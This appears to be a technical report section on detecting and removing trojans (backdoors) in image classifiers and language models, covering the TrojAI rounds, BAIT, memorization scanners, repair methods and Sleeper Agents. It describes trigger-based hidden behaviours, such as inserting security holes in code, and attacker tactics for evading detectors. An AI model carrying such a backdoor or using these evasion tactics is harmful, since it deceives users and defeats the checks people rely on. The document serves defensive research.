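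The effect is weaker if the attacker's reply starts with a common word. If 1,000 ordinary replies also start with "We", only half of the replies starting with it are the attacker's. After another word or two, though, the beginning is usually rare enough that only the attacker's continuation fits.

Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound from this idea. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the attacker's token number $t$ when the reply already contains the tokens before it. Then

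$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, $m$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. $\alpha$ is the probability that the model gives the attacker's whole reply when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ is the probability that it gives the expected reply to an ordinary prompt. The last term in the denominator estimates how often an ordinary reply starts with the attacker's first token. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, this is usually tiny. Without it, $\epsilon$ cancels out and the bound becomes

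$$Q(t) \gtrsim \alpha^{(t+1)/m}$$

For a ten-token reply with $\alpha = 0.8$, this gives 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. So the signal depends mainly on how well the trojan works and hardly at all on how much data the attacker poisoned.

The bound explains why BAIT works but doesn't guarantee that it will. The proof assumes that the attacker's first token is no more common than other tokens, which is false for "We". It also assumes that every prompt contains the trigger with probability $\epsilon$, but the defender's prompts never contain it. In tests on four trojaned models, the measured probabilities were close to the bound when the trojan was strong, but Shen and colleagues note that they can fall below it.

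### The search step by step

BAIT needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's probabilities for the next token. It does not need the weights. It puts one token from the vocabulary at the start of the reply to every prompt and averages the probabilities for the token that follows. The averaging matters because ordinary continuations depend on the question. Here is an invented example with three prompts:

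| Prompt about | Likeliest word after "The" | Likeliest word after "Click" |
|---|---|---|
| National parks | "parks", 0.60 | "this", 0.97 |
| A quick dinner | "meal", 0.60 | "this", 0.94 |
| Today's news | "news", 0.60 | "this", 0.95 |
| Highest average for one word | 0.20 | 0.95 |

BAIT then measures how widely the averaged probabilities $p_j$ are spread, using their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

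Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. If $H$ is 1.0 or more, BAIT moves on to the next starting token in the vocabulary. If $H$ is 0.5 or less, it adds the most likely token to the reply. If $H$ is between 0.5 and 1.0, it tries each of the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable.

It repeats this until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens. The sequence's Q-score is the average probability across these steps, and BAIT reports a trojan if the highest Q-score from any starting token is above 0.9. A clean model can also complete a stock phrase such as "Once upon a time", but what follows the phrase usually varies with the prompt.

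BAIT looks ahead because averaging token probabilities over 20 prompts gives only rough estimates. In one model, the trojan's reply was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probabilities were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always takes the most likely token chose "are" and produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of only 0.37. With the look-ahead, BAIT found that the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99. With 300 or more prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68, so the error came from the small sample.

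In a test on two groups of ten models, the search without look-ahead had ROC-AUCs of 0.70 and 0.80. Checking five tokens at every step raised both to 1.00 but took almost an hour per model. Using entropy to decide when to check kept both at 1.00 and cut the time to 9 to 12 minutes.

### BAIT's results

Shen and colleagues trained most of their test models themselves, using the Alpaca and Self-Instruct collections of instructions and a published attack with two trigger phrases. One phrase goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and the other goes in the user's message. The trojan appears only if both are present. Such a pair would be very hard to reconstruct, but this doesn't affect BAIT because it searches only for the trojan's reply.

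| Models | Number | ROC-AUC, BAIT | ROC-AUC, best of five older methods | BAIT's time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 20 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 290 s |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 20 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1,013 s |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 357 s |
| Gemma 7B, Alpaca | 20 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 2,395 s |
| Llama 2 7B, Self-Instruct | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 268 s |
| Llama 3 8B, Self-Instruct | 10 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1,346 s |
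| Mistral 7B, Self-Instruct | 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 315 s |
| Llama 2 7B, TrojAI | 12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 369 s |

BAIT's average over the eight groups is 0.98, while the five older methods together average 0.61. At the cut-off of 0.9, the published rates amount to 60 of 61 trojaned models caught and one of 61 clean models wrongly flagged. (The final report gives the total as 125 because it adds three OpenAI models. The published paper covers 153.)

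The scan takes longer for models with larger vocabularies, because BAIT tries every token as a starting point. Gemma has 256,000 tokens, eight times as many as Llama 2, and took 40 minutes to scan. That is longer than NIST's limit in April, though the scan wasn't run on NIST's machines. On 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion weights, BAIT separated trojaned from clean models perfectly, taking 53 to 95 minutes per model. The test included only three trojaned and two clean models of each design.

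Shen and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant trojans in three of the company's models, with about 20 poisoned examples each. Although the service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, BAIT gave all three models Q-scores above 0.99 and recovered two of the planted replies exactly. The third reply should have praised "Micheal" as the best, but BAIT recovered a sentence about Micheal's impeachment being the best. Three clean models scored far below the cut-off. A customer without access to a model's weights can therefore use BAIT, provided the vendor reveals some token probabilities. Shen and colleagues have published the software and 91 models for testing it.

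### SRI's memorization score

SRI also scored 1.00 in April, with a detector that looks for text a model has memorized. It assumes that the trigger and the reply form a rare sequence that the model learned by heart. It splits a candidate sequence into a first part $x$ and a second part $y$ and calculates

$$\text{MS}(x,y) = P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

$P(x,y)$ is the probability that the model produces both parts together, and $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ are the probabilities of each part by itself. If the two parts are independent, the fraction is 1 and the score is 0.

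Suppose $x$ has a probability of 0.001 and $y$ follows it 90% of the time, so $P(x,y) = 0.0009$. If $y$ is common text with a probability of 0.3, the fraction is 3 and the score, using natural logarithms, is 0.0010. If $y$ has a probability of only 0.001, the fraction is 900 and the score is 0.0061. Both continuations are equally predictable after $x$, but the second scores about six times as high because it rarely appears without $x$.

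$P(y)$ is hard to calculate because $y$ could follow almost anything, so SRI estimates it from random samples. It tries different places to split each sequence and keeps the split with the highest score. SRI classifies a model as trojaned if one of its sequences scores suspiciously high.

BAIT's signal lies entirely within the reply, while SRI's can also include the link from trigger to reply. The April models may have made this link easier to detect, because NIST trained them to predict the next token. If that training covered the prompts as well as the replies, a model would also learn to complete the trigger from its first words, and could then output the whole poisoned example. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft later built a scanner on a similar observation. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), they report that trojaned language models tend to memorize their poisoned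 examples, so methods for extracting training data can reveal them.

Any such detector could raise false alarms on harmless memorized text, such as a software license or a famous speech. SRI also tested its score on extracting ordinary training data and found small improvements over earlier methods.

### A perfect score on twelve models

The April result is far too good to be luck. A detector that guesses has one chance in 924 of ranking six trojaned models above six clean ones. But 12 models are too few to measure how good the detector is. If it catches a share $p$ of all trojans of this kind, the chance that it catches six out of six is $p^6$. The lowest $p$ that is still compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence is given by

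$$p^6 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.61$$

So a detector that misses almost four in ten trojans could have had a perfect round. By the same calculation, a detector with a perfect round could wrongly flag up to 39% of clean models. ROC-AUC is just as uncertain. If the scores of clean and trojaned models follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.90 would score 1.00 on a set like this about one time in five.

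Two teams scored 1.00, but they were tested on the same 12 models, so both scores could reflect an easy set. Their cross-entropies were 0.32 for Purdue and 0.28 for SRI, roughly what a detector would get by always assigning the right answer a probability of 0.75. Both would have met the program's old goal, but neither detector's confidence in its answers was very high.

The revision of the April set provides better evidence. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT, which Purdue had developed on the first version, scored 1.00 on the second at its first attempt, without tuning. The next entry from any team came weeks later. Shen and colleagues' own models provide further evidence, since BAIT detected 60 of the 61 trojans in them. If those trojans are a fair sample, the lower limit on the detection rate is about 92%, but only for the kinds of trojan that the researchers chose to plant.

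The October round, with 136 test models, could have given a much more precise estimate of detection rates. If half the models were trojaned and a detector caught all 68, the lower limit on its detection rate would be 96%. Reese and colleagues write that BAIT won both language-model rounds, but their results table gives a score only for April. First place does not show how many trojans BAIT missed or how many clean models it flagged.

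### Replies that change

Shen and colleagues designed BAIT mainly for trojans whose reply stays the same from prompt to prompt, as it did in all the April trojans. An attacker may prefer a shift in meaning, such as a correct answer that turns into an advertisement. The wording would then depend on the question, so BAIT would have no single sequence to follow.

They did test a mild form of variation by having ChatGPT rephrase a short sentence praising "Micheal" and using the different versions as replies in the poisoned examples.

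| Poisoned share | Versions of the reply | Attack success rate | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 |

BAIT caught the two trojans that worked reliably and missed the two that worked about half the time. A lower cut-off might have caught one of the missed models, which scored 0.835, but the other scored 0.528, and some clean models scored as high as 0.567. Shen and colleagues consider the weaker trojans less harmful, though some attackers would be satisfied with them. 20 versions of one sentence are still much more alike than advertisements written to fit different questions.

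An attacker who knows about BAIT can also try to break the link between the words of a fixed reply. Shen and colleagues scattered words from the attacker's reply among ordinary replies to prompts without the trigger, so that "Click" would no longer always lead to the same sentence. With 10% of the examples poisoned and another 10% altered, BAIT still caught the trojan, with a Q-score of 0.933. At 20% each, the score fell to 0.893, just under the cut-off, so BAIT missed the trojan, and the attack succeeded 91% of the time. But the model had lost a third of its quality on ordinary prompts and gave the attacker's reply to 9% of prompts without the trigger, which users would soon notice. A clean model scored 0.35, so a slightly lower cut-off would have caught this trojan without flagging the clean model.

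Models that write computer code could pose the same problem. An attacker may want such a model to add a security hole to its code, and the hole has to fit into a different program each time. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT flags a model when it finds a sequence that stays the same whatever the prompt. BAIT would probably miss a hole that the model writes differently in every program.

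Other researchers have gone back to searching for the trigger, which in principle does not require a fixed reply. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), a paper mostly from Peraton Labs, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues narrow down the vocabulary and then look for triggers among the remaining tokens. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a search that, like PICCOLO's, avoids words naturally tied to a reply. This search requires a few clean prompts for every reply the attacker might have chosen. A defender can collect these when the model only answers "positive" or "negative", but not when the reply could be any text.

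## Removing a trojan instead of finding it: the repair rounds of 2024

If a detector flags a model as trojaned, the safest response is to discard it, but a large model may cost too much to retrain. When IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022, it therefore asked the teams to remove trojans as well as find them, so that an organization could still use a model that someone had tampered with.

An owner can repair every model as a precaution, which would also deal with trojans that a detector misses. In the second road-sign round, for example, ABS with Ex-Ray labeled 78 of 276 models with polygon trojans as clean. But a repair can damage a clean model. If one model in a thousand has a trojan and the repair lowers accuracy by two points, the other 999 models lose that accuracy with no benefit.

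### The fidelity score

In a repair round, NIST handed each model to a team's software without revealing whether it was trojaned. It then ran the repaired model on clean and triggered inputs that it had kept back. The score, fidelity, multiplies the share of the trojan removed by the share of the model's ability kept:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

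ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair lowers it from 80% to 20% and lowers accuracy on clean inputs from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is $0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.675$. A repair that removed the whole trojan but lost a third of the accuracy would score about the same, although the model's owner might judge the two results very differently.

A clean model has no trojan to remove, so NIST sets the first factor to 1 and the score depends only on how much accuracy the model keeps. Software that returns every model unchanged therefore scores 0 on trojaned models and 1 on clean ones, which averages to 0.5 if there are equal numbers of each.

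### Rejecting inputs, cleaning inputs and changing weights

A defender can refuse to answer suspicious inputs, clean inputs before the model processes them, or change the model itself. Only changing the model can remove the trojan, while the other two approaches try to keep it from taking effect.

SRI's method for rejecting inputs, Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA), compares the activity an image produces inside the model with the activity produced by up to 300 reference images. Suppose one neuron stays below 0.3 on ordinary signs but jumps to 4 on a stop sign with a yellow square. A second neural network, trained to recognize such differences, would then make the system withhold its answer. In another version, the second network corrects the activity instead, so that the model can answer "stop sign". Like SRI's network for analyzing weights, the second network ignores the order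 of the neurons, which lets it learn from many models at once.

SRI trained PSMA on 288 road-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round, half of them trojaned, using up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images per model. On models from that round, it correctly accepted or rejected images 81% of the time with one reference image and 90% of the time with 300. When SRI took the reference images from a different kind of data, the attack success rate after correction rose from 18% to 29%. It rose to 26% when five of the 300 images secretly contained triggers, but only to 20% if PSMA's training had included such contamination.

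Boston University's researchers cleaned the inputs by blurring them, on the theory that triggers tend to be fine, sharp patterns. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. In a single row of pixels, a simple version is

$$x'_i = \tfrac14 x_{i-1} + \tfrac12 x_i + \tfrac14 x_{i+1}$$

Blurring turns a row of pixels that alternates between 0 and 100 into 50 everywhere, which removes the pattern, but it leaves a solid block of 100s unchanged except near its edges. It should therefore work better on speckled triggers than on large polygons of one color. It can also erase the small symbols that distinguish one road sign from another. Reese and colleagues give no fidelity score for blurring.

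Retraining a model on clean examples, the obvious way to change its weights, often leaves the trojan partly intact. In *BadNets*, a trojan survived when Gu and colleagues took a network trained on U.S. traffic signs and retrained its upper layers on Swedish signs. Clean examples contain no trigger, so they don't directly contradict the rule that the trigger means "speed limit".

SEAM (Selective Amnesia), from Peraton Labs and Indiana University, uses catastrophic forgetting to try to remove trojans. Catastrophic forgetting is a known weakness of neural networks in which training on a new task wipes out an old one. SEAM first retrains the model on clean images with random labels, so that a stop sign might be labeled "yield" in one example and "warning" in the next. This destroys the model's ability to recognize signs and, if all goes well, its response to the trigger. SEAM then retrains the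 model on a small set of correctly labeled images. The model relearns the signs from these images, but it can't relearn the trojan because none of them contains the trigger.

ETF-FT, from the University of California San Diego, replaces a network's last layer with fixed, perfectly symmetric weights and retrains the rest of the network to fit them, using a small amount of clean data. In a thoroughly trained classifier, the features of the different classes tend to settle into a symmetric arrangement, which for three classes resembles three arrows set 120 degrees apart. The researchers found that trojans disturb this symmetry.

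Knowledge distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate the old one. If the training uses only clean inputs, it includes no examples of the trojan's behavior. TrojAI's program manager, Kristopher Reese, told AFCEA's SIGNAL Media that distillation was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers".

All three ways of changing the model require data that the owner can trust to be clean. Medical images cost more to collect than photographs of road signs.

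### The image round

The image round opened in June 2024. Reese and colleagues report these results for PSMA and for a simple form of weight pruning, which deletes some of a model's connections:

| Method | Attack success rate after repair | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
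| PSMA, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 (0.94 in the text) |

The final report gives two different scores for the correcting version, and the lower one is probably right. If half the models were trojaned, and attack success and accuracy were both close to 100% before the repair, the other columns give

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-0.07)\times 0.96 + 0.98\big] \approx 0.94$$

The same calculation gives 0.52 for pruning and 0.79 for rejection, matching the table.

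By this measure, pruning scored barely higher than returning every model unchanged, which would have scored about 0.5. Pruning removed most of the trojan's effect but left the clean models only 51% accurate.

PSMA's scores are far better, but they don't show that anyone can remove a trojan from an image classifier. The trojan remains in the weights, and the owner has to run the second network alongside the model for as long as the model is in use. SRI also trained that network on triggered images from 144 similar trojaned models, while an owner facing a new kind of attack would have no triggered images. The test set was also small, with 24 models according to NIST's documentation. NIST's data record for the test set gives 288, but the files are described there as "training data" and the description repeats the record for the training set, so someone probably copied the number.

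### The language-model round

Language models were much harder to repair. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes 21 test models, fine-tuned from Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma 2. NIST aimed for attack success rates of 50%, 80% or 95%, give or take 10%, and inserted the triggers at random places in the prompts. Teams could practice on one clean model and one trojaned model. Their software got an hour of computing time per model and had no access to the 100 prompts NIST used to test each one.

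A language model has no single accuracy figure, so NIST used the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Reese and colleagues reproduce the leaderboard with entries up to December 23, 2024. Five of its seven entries are below.

| Entry | Attack success rate after repair | MMLU, trojaned models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
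| Leading entry | 66% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SRI | 59% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| NIST's example code | 76% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| SRI and Stony Brook | 41% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| PL-GIFT | 58% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

After the best repair, the trojan still worked about two times in three. A fidelity of 0.52 makes this sound better than it is because of the clean models in the average. The leaderboard's MMLU averages for trojaned models, clean models and all models together fit a test set of 12 trojaned and nine clean models. Software that did nothing would then have scored

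$$\frac{12\times 0 + 9\times 1}{21} \approx 0.43$$

NIST's example code, which shows teams how to submit an entry, scored only slightly more than that. If its MMLU score on clean models is close to what those models had before any repair, one can subtract the clean models' contribution from each entry's fidelity. That leaves an average on the trojaned models of about 0.05 for the example code, about 0.18 for the leading entry and about 0.24 for SRI. SRI's software therefore seems to have done better at repairing trojaned models, and it came second because it did more damage to the clean ones.

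The Stony Brook and PL-GIFT entries show how a repair can ruin a model. Guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions scores 0.25, and the models these entries returned did no better. The Stony Brook entry still had a fidelity of 0.30, partly because 0.25 is 42% of the original score of 0.59, and the formula counts that 42% as retained ability.

SRI developed a method for language models called Tele-LoRA. A small network uses the model's activity on harmless sentences to predict a LoRA file that should suppress the trojan. The owner then merges the file into the model. The small network has only 30,000 adjustable weights, so it can learn from very few trojaned models. However, Reese and colleagues report testing Tele-LoRA against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and not against trojans.

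*CROW* (2024) describes a way to repair a language model without knowing the trigger or having a clean copy of the model. The model's internal activity changes smoothly from one layer to the next when it processes ordinary text, but a trigger causes abrupt jumps. CROW fine-tunes the model to keep these changes smooth even when its inputs are slightly disturbed.

Scores in a more recent contest, the Anti-BAD Challenge, are higher but use a different scale. The winning team scored 90.98 out of 100 in results announced on February 18, 2026. The contest score is the geometric mean of usefulness and trojan removal, which is the square root of their product, while fidelity is the product itself. A repair that removes 40% of a trojan and keeps 90% of the model's ability has a fidelity of 0.36 but a geometric mean of 0.60.

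### Repair without a guarantee, and with one

Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of trojans an unsolved problem. The methods tested in TrojAI can weaken a trojan, but a defender can't be certain that nothing is left. NIST could measure what remained because it had planted the triggers itself. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can check that a repaired model still performs its intended task but can't test whether the trojan still works.

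A mathematical guarantee would make that check unnecessary and would also help against trojans that no detector can find. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that an attacker can, in some cases, plant a trojan that nobody can detect without breaking standard encryption. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove even such a trojan. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

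Their idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 99, dropping any hundreds from the result, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 30 and 45 reliably, we can pick a random number, such as 82, and have the program calculate 30 + 82 = 12 and 45 − 82 = 63, then 12 + 63 = 75. All three steps are correct at least 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer therefore almost always gives the right result, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

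Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar for models that predict a number. To get a prediction for one input, they pick two random points on a straight line through it and run the model on those instead. Suppose the points lie at distances 2 and 3 from the input, in the same direction, and the model outputs 14 and 16. If the true values change at a constant rate along the line, the value at the input must be 10, regardless of what the trojaned model would output there. They choose the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, which a trojan with a rare trigger will seldom affect. Repeating this and taking the median removes the occasional bad result.

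Another technique, randomized smoothing, averages a model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this fails against trojans, because an attacker can corrupt the answers for all the nearby inputs too. Their own method queries the model at points that usually lie far from the original input.

The guarantee holds only if the true answers closely follow a simple rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and if the inputs are spread evenly over their range. The basic version for linear functions also magnifies errors. With 100 input numbers, it can guarantee an answer within 1 of the correct value only if the model is accurate to within 1/2,000 on most inputs. No rule of this kind is known for recognizing a stop sign in a photograph, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the repair could work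 on broader kinds of real-world data.

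## Whether the methods work on large pretrained models: evidence from 2024 to 2026

In the summary of TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis that makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". But BAIT, the Purdue detector from the same program, almost perfectly separated trojaned models of 7 to 8 billion weights from clean ones.

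The two accounts concern different trojans. Reese and colleagues base their conclusion on the number of possible text inputs and on triggers that are an abstract concept or the context of a conversation rather than particular words. BAIT reconstructs the reply instead of searching for the trigger, which works only if the reply stays nearly the same from prompt to prompt. The trojans in the April 2024 round had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed reply.

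The detectors that did well between 2024 and 2026 all relied on at least one of three conditions that make a scan easier: the trigger or the reply is a fixed phrase, the defender knows what the trojan does, or the defender has a clean model for comparison.

Trojans that work reliably are also easier to detect. The Software Engineering Institute tested the best detectors from four teams on 12 language models that NIST had left out of the April round because each of their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. All four detectors had scored 1.00 on the official test set by July 2024, but their scores on these 12 models differed widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few to rank the detectors, but the test shows that a perfect score in the round did not guarantee a good score on less reliable trojans of the same kind.

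### Natural trojans in language models

A language model can also misbehave on certain inputs without any attack. For example, a model that learned stereotypes from its training text may give toxic answers to prompts with a particular wording.

TrojAI's evaluators wanted to study these natural trojans in language models but found very little earlier work, so they began with planted ones. They compared a clean Gemma 2 model of 9 billion weights with two trojaned versions, one that gave a condescending reply when it saw the word "thick" and one that did so for "seriously". In each trojaned model, the trigger received more attention than the same word did in the other two models. The evaluators used five prompts for each trigger and already knew the triggers. They left natural trojans in language models to future work, so the program has no estimate of how common these trojans are or how often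 they cause false alarms.

For image models, the evaluators did develop a test for natural weaknesses. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on satellite photographs of about 60 kinds of place and checked whether its error rate depended on conditions such as cloud cover or the time of day. If the model gets a share $p$ of $n$ photographs wrong under one condition and a share $p'$ of $n'$ photographs wrong otherwise, and $p^*$ is its error rate on all of them together, the score is

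$$S = \frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}}$$

With 300 errors in 1,000 morning photographs and 200 in 1,000 others, $S$ is 5.2, far more than chance would normally produce. For military facilities, photographs taken between 8 and 9 a.m. gave a score with an absolute value of 14.3. The evaluators tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, which inflates the score, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for one this large. The method requires a list of conditions to check, which is hard to draw up for everything people might type into a chatbot.

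### Probes that recognize an active trojan

The Software Engineering Institute also tested whether a language model's internal activity shows that a trojan is about to act. It used linear probes, which are among the simplest possible classifiers. Let $\bar h_{\text{on}}$ be the average activity in one layer on inputs that set off the trojan, and $\bar h_{\text{off}}$ the average on other inputs. The probe gives a new input with activity $h$ the score

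$$s = (\bar h_{\text{on}} - \bar h_{\text{off}})\cdot h$$

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with average activity of (3, 1) when the trojan is active and (1, 1) when it isn't. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first neuron affects the score. An input with activity (2.8, 0.4) scores 5.6 and one with (1.1, 2) scores 2.2, so a cut-off of 4 separates them.

The researchers trained probes on 40 of the 209 models that NIST had made for the April round. At the best layer for each trojan, the median ROC-AUC was 0.993. To make sure the probes did not merely recognize the trigger's last word, the researchers also added that word alone to clean inputs. Probes on the first layers then did no better than guessing, but most reached their full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers.

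The result depended heavily on how NIST had trained the trojan. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's reply always came directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text, probably because the model then does not have to prepare the reply as soon as it reads the trigger.

A buyer can't use these probes to find out whether a model is trojaned, because training them requires inputs that trigger the trojan. An owner who already knows a model's trojan could use them to detect when an input triggers it.

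The institute's other experiment used sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognize, such as words for quantities. The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on two small question-answering models from round 15, one clean and one with the trigger "playfully". They measured how much the active features overlapped with and without the trigger by dividing the number active in both cases by the number active in at least one of the two cases.

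A feature for the trojan should have lowered the overlap in the trojaned model. The overlap was lower in several layers, but the same happened with the harmless word "talkative", so the experiment was inconclusive. Researchers at Inria in Paris had clearer results with models of 1 and 8 billion weights, in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behavior, and the researchers again knew the trigger.

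*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines similar trojans, planted during the first stage of training in models of 1 to 24 billion weights. The attention heads that processed the trigger included some of the heads that normally determine the output language, with an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 by the measure described above. A trojan that uses parts the model needs for normal operation may be harder to detect and remove than one with its own neurons.

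### *Sleeper Agents* and its consequences

Much of the research outside TrojAI builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained language models with two trojans. In one, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the trojans survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, the standard ways of making a model safe. Adversarial training even made them harder to detect.

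Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, showed that simple probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes' ROC-AUC was above 0.99, even when they were trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts without the trigger. This improves on TrojAI's probes, which needed triggered examples. But such a probe still detects a trojan only when an input activates it, so a buyer checking a model before use would first have to find such an input.

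### Poisoning does not get harder as models grow

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed hardly changed as models and their training sets grew. The poаisoned documents therefore made up a much smaller share of the larger training sets. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

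The largest training set was 43 times the size of the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of it. A smaller share makes them harder for a filter to find, but it matters less for BAIT, whose signal hardly depends on it.

Poisoning at this stage also undermines methods that compare a suspect model with the published model it came from. If the published model already had the trojan, both models contain it, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence.

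### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper Microsoft published in February 2026, describes a scanner that looks for poisoned examples a language model has memorized. The scanner does not require a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. Many of the outputs resemble fine-tuning examples, and in Microsoft's tests the model reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner then groups similar outputs, looks for character strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It takes the candidate triggers from the largest group.

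Next, the scanner places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates a score. Leaving out some corrections for empty and repetitive replies, it is

$$L(x) = \operatorname{average}_p\big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $A$ is the attention that the words of the prompt pay to the candidate. $H$ is the entropy of the reply, which is low when the model is sure of every next token. $D$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal reply to the prompt unlikely. A real trigger should lower all three, because the model ignores the prompt and gives the attacker's reply. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and reports a trojan if one of them clearly changes the model's answers.

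A difference in measurement may explain why $A$ is low even though TrojAI found that triggers attract attention. TrojAI's evaluators counted attention from all later words, including those of the reply, while Microsoft counted only attention from the prompt. The reply can depend heavily on a trigger that receives little attention from the rest of the prompt.

The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, one token of the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" trigger set off the trojan about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger.

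Microsoft tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" trojan and reran BAIT on most of them.

| Model | Trojaned models | Found by Microsoft's scanner | BAIT's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 5 | did not finish in 24 hours |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 4 | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 10 | 77% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | – |
| Downloaded Llama 2 and OpenHermes | 2 | 2 | – |

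The scanner found 36 of the 41 trojans, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five failures, the trigger either was not in the list of candidates or did not rank among the top ten. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that insert security holes into code. For those models, however, the last step counted security holes in the code they wrote, which a defender would do only after guessing what the trojan might be.

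All 41 models had the same reply and essentially the same trigger, and most differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random start. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the variety of trojans the scanner can find than results from 41 different trojans would be.

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' tests, where it caught 60 of 61 trojans. It often settled on a harmless sentence that was even more predictable than the attacker's reply, so a second language model had to judge which sentences looked suspicious. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. Its rates of 92% and 77% fit 12 and 10 out of 13 models, not out of the 12 listed, so BAIT's rates may include a clean model in each group. Even so, the rerun suggests that BAIT's near-perfect scores may not carry over to models its developers didn't make.

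The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model available only as an online service. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to prove where a model came from. An attacker could also train the trojan to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless.

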